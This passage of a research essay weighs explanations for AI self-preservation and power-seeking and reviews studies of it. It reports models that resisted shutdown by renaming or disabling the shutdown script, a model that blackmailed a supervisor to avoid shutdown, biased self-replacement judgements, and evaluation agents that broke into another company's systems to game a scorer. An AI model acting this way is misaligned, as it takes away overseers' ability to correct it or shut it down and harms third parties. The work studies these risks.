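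The likeness is weaker for values. A language model outputs token probabilities, and ordinarily no critic takes part while it writes. We could still estimate V(s,g) by stopping the model partway through a task, letting it continue many times, and averaging the scores. Repeating this with other requests and averaging over them would give the goal-averaged value b(s). But an experimenter looking for b(s) inside the network would have no value output to start from. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far networks without an explicit planner plan towards internally represented goals, though they see evidence that the necessary elements can occur.

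The goal is also written in ordinary language. In the fork, the code for goal A has exactly one meaning, but a prompt can contain a developer's general rules, a user's request and a hint about what matters most, and the model has to infer which takes priority. It's also hard to give a language model a blank goal, because even a prompt without a task usually addresses it as an assistant.

The biggest difference is that the agent in the fork starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model is pretrained on text about money, office politics, coups and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. That text also describes AI systems. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. Ngo and colleagues later found that a version of GPT-4 answered 85% of such questions correctly. They add that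 some models change their output to match AI systems described in their training data, even when the descriptions include no sample output. A model could therefore resist shutdown because its training text describes AI systems that do.

This leaves at least four explanations when a language model avoids shutdown or seeks more access than it should have.

| Explanation | When the behaviour should appear | What should reduce it |
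|---|---|---|
| Default drive | Even when the task gives no reason for it | Further training, or an instruction strong enough to outweigh it |
| Planning from the supplied goal | When staying on or gaining access helps with the task | A different task, or a constraint that outranks the task |
| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles what people have written about AI | Different training text |
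| Ambiguous instructions | When the prompt leaves it unclear what the user wants most | A clearer prompt |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, an unclear prompt may lead it to the wrong goal, which it may then plan for competently.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The shutdown experiments mentioned earlier came from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

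How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the prompt. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With an added instruction to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of attempts. Its rate fell to 2% with an instruction that put shutdown above all others.

This pattern suggests that GPT-5 and o3 were planning from the supplied goal or were confused about which instruction took priority. Ambiguity doesn't explain Grok 4's 67% well, because the prompt had already addressed the conflict with the task. Grok 4 may have given the task too much weight, or it may have had some drive to continue that only a very strong instruction could outweigh. Thorstad notes that the problem was largely limited to Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other 12 models could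 count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment for *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down. Each row below covers 1,000 episodes.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
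|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates how much the model resisted, because many of the other actions were attempts to submit its answers early or save its work. In the second condition, the model sometimes went further, with actions such as renaming the shutdown script or removing the permission to run it. Whenever it failed to comply in that condition, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the main task or keeping its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also expressed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Planning from the supplied goal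 and ambiguous instructions would each explain these records well.

The last two rows are more informative about a default drive. A model attached to its own survival should resist most when it is about to be wiped, and should be somewhat reluctant to shut down even after its task is done. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found neither pattern. They also tested o3 and o4-mini with the clarified instructions, with and without the threat of being wiped, and in the version where shutdown came after the task. Neither model resisted in any of these tests, which had 500 episodes each.

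Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A weak drive, like the small bonus for useful states in the fork, could also be present without causing any failures. Even in the version where the task was finished, the model was asked to shut down, and that request could outweigh a mild preference for staying on. To look for such a preference, an experimenter would have to let a model that had finished its task choose between two equally good endings, only one of which kept it running, without requesting either.

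Rajamanoharan and Nanda draw a similarly limited conclusion. They say their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but that this environment can't measure one because models in it respond so strongly to the wording of prompts. In their tests, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own.

### Threats of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic ran experiments in which the models themselves were threatened. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that models from many developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in such scenarios.

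This fits a default drive for self-preservation, but it also fits two of the other explanations. The model may have been planning from a supplied goal, since shutdown would have ended whatever work it was doing, or imitating a familiar plot in which a machine learns a secret just before someone switches it off. Changing one feature of the scenario at a time would help separate these explanations. If a model blackmailed the supervisor when it had no task that shutdown could disrupt, planning from a supplied goal would be a less likely explanation. If it did so when nobody planned to shut it down, self-preservation would be an unlikely explanation and imitation a more plausible one.

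In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues instead changed the model's assigned role. They gave 23 models the test scores of a current AI system and its proposed replacement. The replacement always scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points. They asked each model twice whether to switch, telling it once that it was the current system and once that it was the replacement. Their self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when assigned that role, but switching when assigned the role of the replacement.

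The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answered without first reasoning at length, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own role 25% of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that the models did this extremely rarely, so their answers depended on which system they were told they were.

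This is weaker evidence of a default drive than the name of the measure implies. The models argued for whichever system the prompt assigned to them. An assigned role can work like a supplied goal, and people often defend their own jobs in the text that models train on. Migliarini and colleagues also asked for a neutral evaluator's verdict. Answers given in the replacement's role consistently agreed with that verdict, but for the models with the highest rates, answers given in the old system's role did not. The threat of being replaced may distort judgement more than the hope of replacing another system does. But the replacement always had the better scores, so anyone arguing for it had the stronger case. A fairer control would have the model play a salesperson for one of the two systems. If its answers reversed just as often, the cause would be advocacy, not self-preservation.

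Extra instructions had mixed effects on two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the prompt told the models to accept replacement, the rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% for the Instruct version, which answers directly, and from 33.2% to 3.2% for the Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering. The Instruct version's remaining 32.1% is some of the better evidence for a tendency that can work against an instruction, but it could also mean that this version followed its assigned role more closely than the added sentence.

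Migliarini and colleagues then used real product names and published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had higher scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either replacement would have taken Gemini 2.5 Pro out of use, so a drive to keep operating doesn't by itself explain the difference. It looks more like brand loyalty, which the model could have learned from its training text or its developer's tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so its very low self-preservation rate may partly reflect a tendency to defer too readily.

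### Before and after reinforcement learning

If training on many tasks produces a default drive, the drive should grow during that training. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade suggested something similar, that self-preserving behaviour could come partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding, where the reward depends mainly on a correct final answer. Strictly speaking, though, that mechanism would produce a strong tendency to finish tasks, so a model would avoid shutdown only while it had a task to finish.

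Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested the idea on OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), they gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios, which cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another language model judged whether each response contained such behaviour. The training had three stages: imitating example answers, then learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR.

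| Point in training | Responses with instrumental behaviour | 95% interval | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 78% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

Alparslan and colleagues mainly compare the final model with the one that had only imitated examples. But RLVR began after the model had also learned from pairs, so RLVR itself lowered the rate from 38.2% to 11.8%. The rise to 46.1% is less certain, because the two judges agreed on only 55% of the responses at that point, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, went from 35.5% after imitating examples to 22.4% at the end of training.

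These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning on many tasks always strengthens instrumental behaviour. They are weaker evidence about a default drive for power, because power may never have been useful in the training tasks. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a maths or coding task gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. A partly finished solution with clear, checked steps is useful for most maths problems, so a value learned by averaging over these tasks' goals would favour careful working.

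The experimenters also cut off every response at a length of 1,024, probably in tokens. If RLVR taught the model to reason for longer, the later copies may have reached the limit more often before proposing anything, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's goals.

The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which had reinforcement learning for reasoning, had a much lower self-preservation rate than the Instruct version, but reasoning before answering, rather than the training itself, may account for most of the gap. When Migliarini and colleagues switched off reasoning in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, without changing its training, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6%. The rate for the OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% to 37.9% as they raised its reasoning effort. If models were working out afresh each time that survival serves their goals, we might expect more reasoning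 to increase resistance, but here it reduced it. However, reasoning may also help a model recognise a test. When the prompt announced an evaluation, the Thinking version's rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the Instruct version's hardly changed.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) asked how easily a prompt can turn such behaviour on or off. He gave the same 76 scenarios to several versions of Qwen3 and added one of two short texts to the end of each prompt. One told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and to preserve its ability to act. The other required openness and obedience, and forbade deception and resisting shutdown.

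| Version of Qwen3-30B | Instrumental responses, first text | Instrumental responses, second text |
|---|---|---|
| Base, with pretraining only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The Instruct and Thinking versions mostly did what the added text told them to do. This suggests that they planned from the supplied goal rather than from a strong default drive, since such a drive should have produced more resistance under the second text. But both texts were explicit orders about instrumental behaviour, and Hoscilowicz did not run the scenarios without either one, so the results don't show what the models would do by default.

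The Base version had no training to follow instructions and no reinforcement learning, yet 60% of its usable responses to the first text contained instrumental behaviour. It had learned from pretraining alone how an AI system in such a scenario might scheme, and could have been imitating that. Its higher rate under the second text needn't reflect a drive, because a model without instruction training follows any order less reliably.

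### What human writing contributes

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether writing about AI causes such behaviour. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action would always help with many possible goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

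| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the internet | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The experimenters generated the extra text, about 1% of the training data, to match situations in the main questions. They generated none for the held-out questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% on those questions shows that the models applied what they had learned about well-behaved AI to new situations. Extra text about misaligned AI made no difference on the held-out questions.

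The rates of 45% and 51% are close to the 50% expected from guessing the action at random, so they don't show a strong tendency to seek power in either model. The experiment does show that text about AI can change how often a model makes instrumentally useful choices, without any reinforcement learning. The effect persisted after further training on example answers and preferred responses. When the prompt then asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary internet text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with extra text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

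Anthropic's researchers take a similar view of the company's blackmail experiments. The Next Web (2026) quotes them as believing that the behaviour came from internet text in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself. This fits what Tice and colleagues found in much smaller models, but a model could also learn a strategy from stories and use it because it serves the task. According to a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the company has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a broader search through simulated deployments found new kinds of harmful behaviour. Training that fixes a model's behaviour in one well-known scenario may leave the cause in place in others.

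Human text is therefore a confound for every result in this section. A language model that gathers resources it doesn't need may have learned this tendency from training on many tasks, or from human text before the first task.

### An intrusion aimed at the scorer

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about the motives of newer models. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, including some based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined the agents' records. They judge in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

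Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Access to Hugging Face was a means to that end, which fits planning from a given task better than a default drive for power. Activity around the attack also fell after it had produced nothing useful about the scorer, though many agents' runs had ended by then. Ambiguous instructions explain little here, because the agents recognised that their actions were out of scope and unethical.

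Agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and some crashed or ended their own runs in doing so, which a strong drive for self-preservation should have prevented. Wijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation partly to a belief that the group's research would be broadly useful and partly to a general inclination to help peers. That inclination is closer to a default tendency than anything else in the incident, but it is a tendency to help other agents rather than to seek power.

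The incident also raises a possibility missing from the argument about power, that training on many tasks could give a model a drive for high scores. Reinforcement learning rewards satisfying the scorer on every scored task, but may reward gathering resources on only some. If such training does give a model a default drive, then by Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb about consistent reward, a drive for high scores is at least as likely as a drive for power. The agents at OpenAI were in an evaluation where scoring well was also their task, so the incident can't show whether they would have cared about a score that nobody had asked them to earn.

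### Few goals against many goals

None of these experiments varies the number of goals a model trains on. Alparslan and colleagues followed one model through training, and Migliarini and colleagues compared models that differ in almost every respect. Researchers could test the claim directly by training identical copies of one pretrained model, some on a few goals and others on many, with the same amount of computing for each.

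The tasks would have to make some form of power useful. They could take place in a simulated office, for example, where a model can ask for a larger budget or wider permissions before it starts work. The number of goals should vary separately from whether power ever gets in the way. In the fork, training on B, C and D covers three goals but never penalises an agent for going to the hub, while training on A and B covers only two and does. There would then be four kinds of training:

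| | Extra permissions help with every task | Extra permissions hurt on some tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Few goals | Could produce a want or a habit | Should teach the model when to avoid them |
| Many goals | Where the claim most clearly predicts a default drive | Tests whether a drive survives correction |

After training, each model would face two kinds of new tasks. In neutral tasks, extra permissions would neither help nor hurt, so a consistent preference for them would need some other cause. In opposing tasks, asking for permissions would take extra time or break a rule the user had clearly stated. As with the sealed hub, the researchers would also check each model's predictions, and would count a request as evidence of a drive for power only if the model had predicted that the permissions would be useless.

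Models trained with the same amount of computing may still differ in skill. A model trained on few goals gets more practice at each one, while a model trained on many may become better at unfamiliar tasks, including finding and using permissions. The researchers could save copies of each model throughout training and also compare copies that succeed equally often on the test tasks.

To separate the effects of training from those of human text, researchers would give the original model the same tests and measure how much each kind of training changed its behaviour. They could also replace permissions with an unfamiliar object that has the same uses but a made-up name. If the preference appeared only when the prompt used words such as "access" or "control", it would probably come from human writing. If it also appeared with the made-up object, and was stronger after training on many goals,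 the object's usefulness for many goals would be the better explanation.

Such a test would need more scenarios than most experiments on instrumental behaviour have used. With 76 per model, as in the tests of OLMo-3 and Qwen3, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 percentage points, such as 25% against 46%. To have the same chance of detecting 25% against 35%, they would need about 330 scenarios per model. They would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, since two copies trained in the same way can behave differently by chance.
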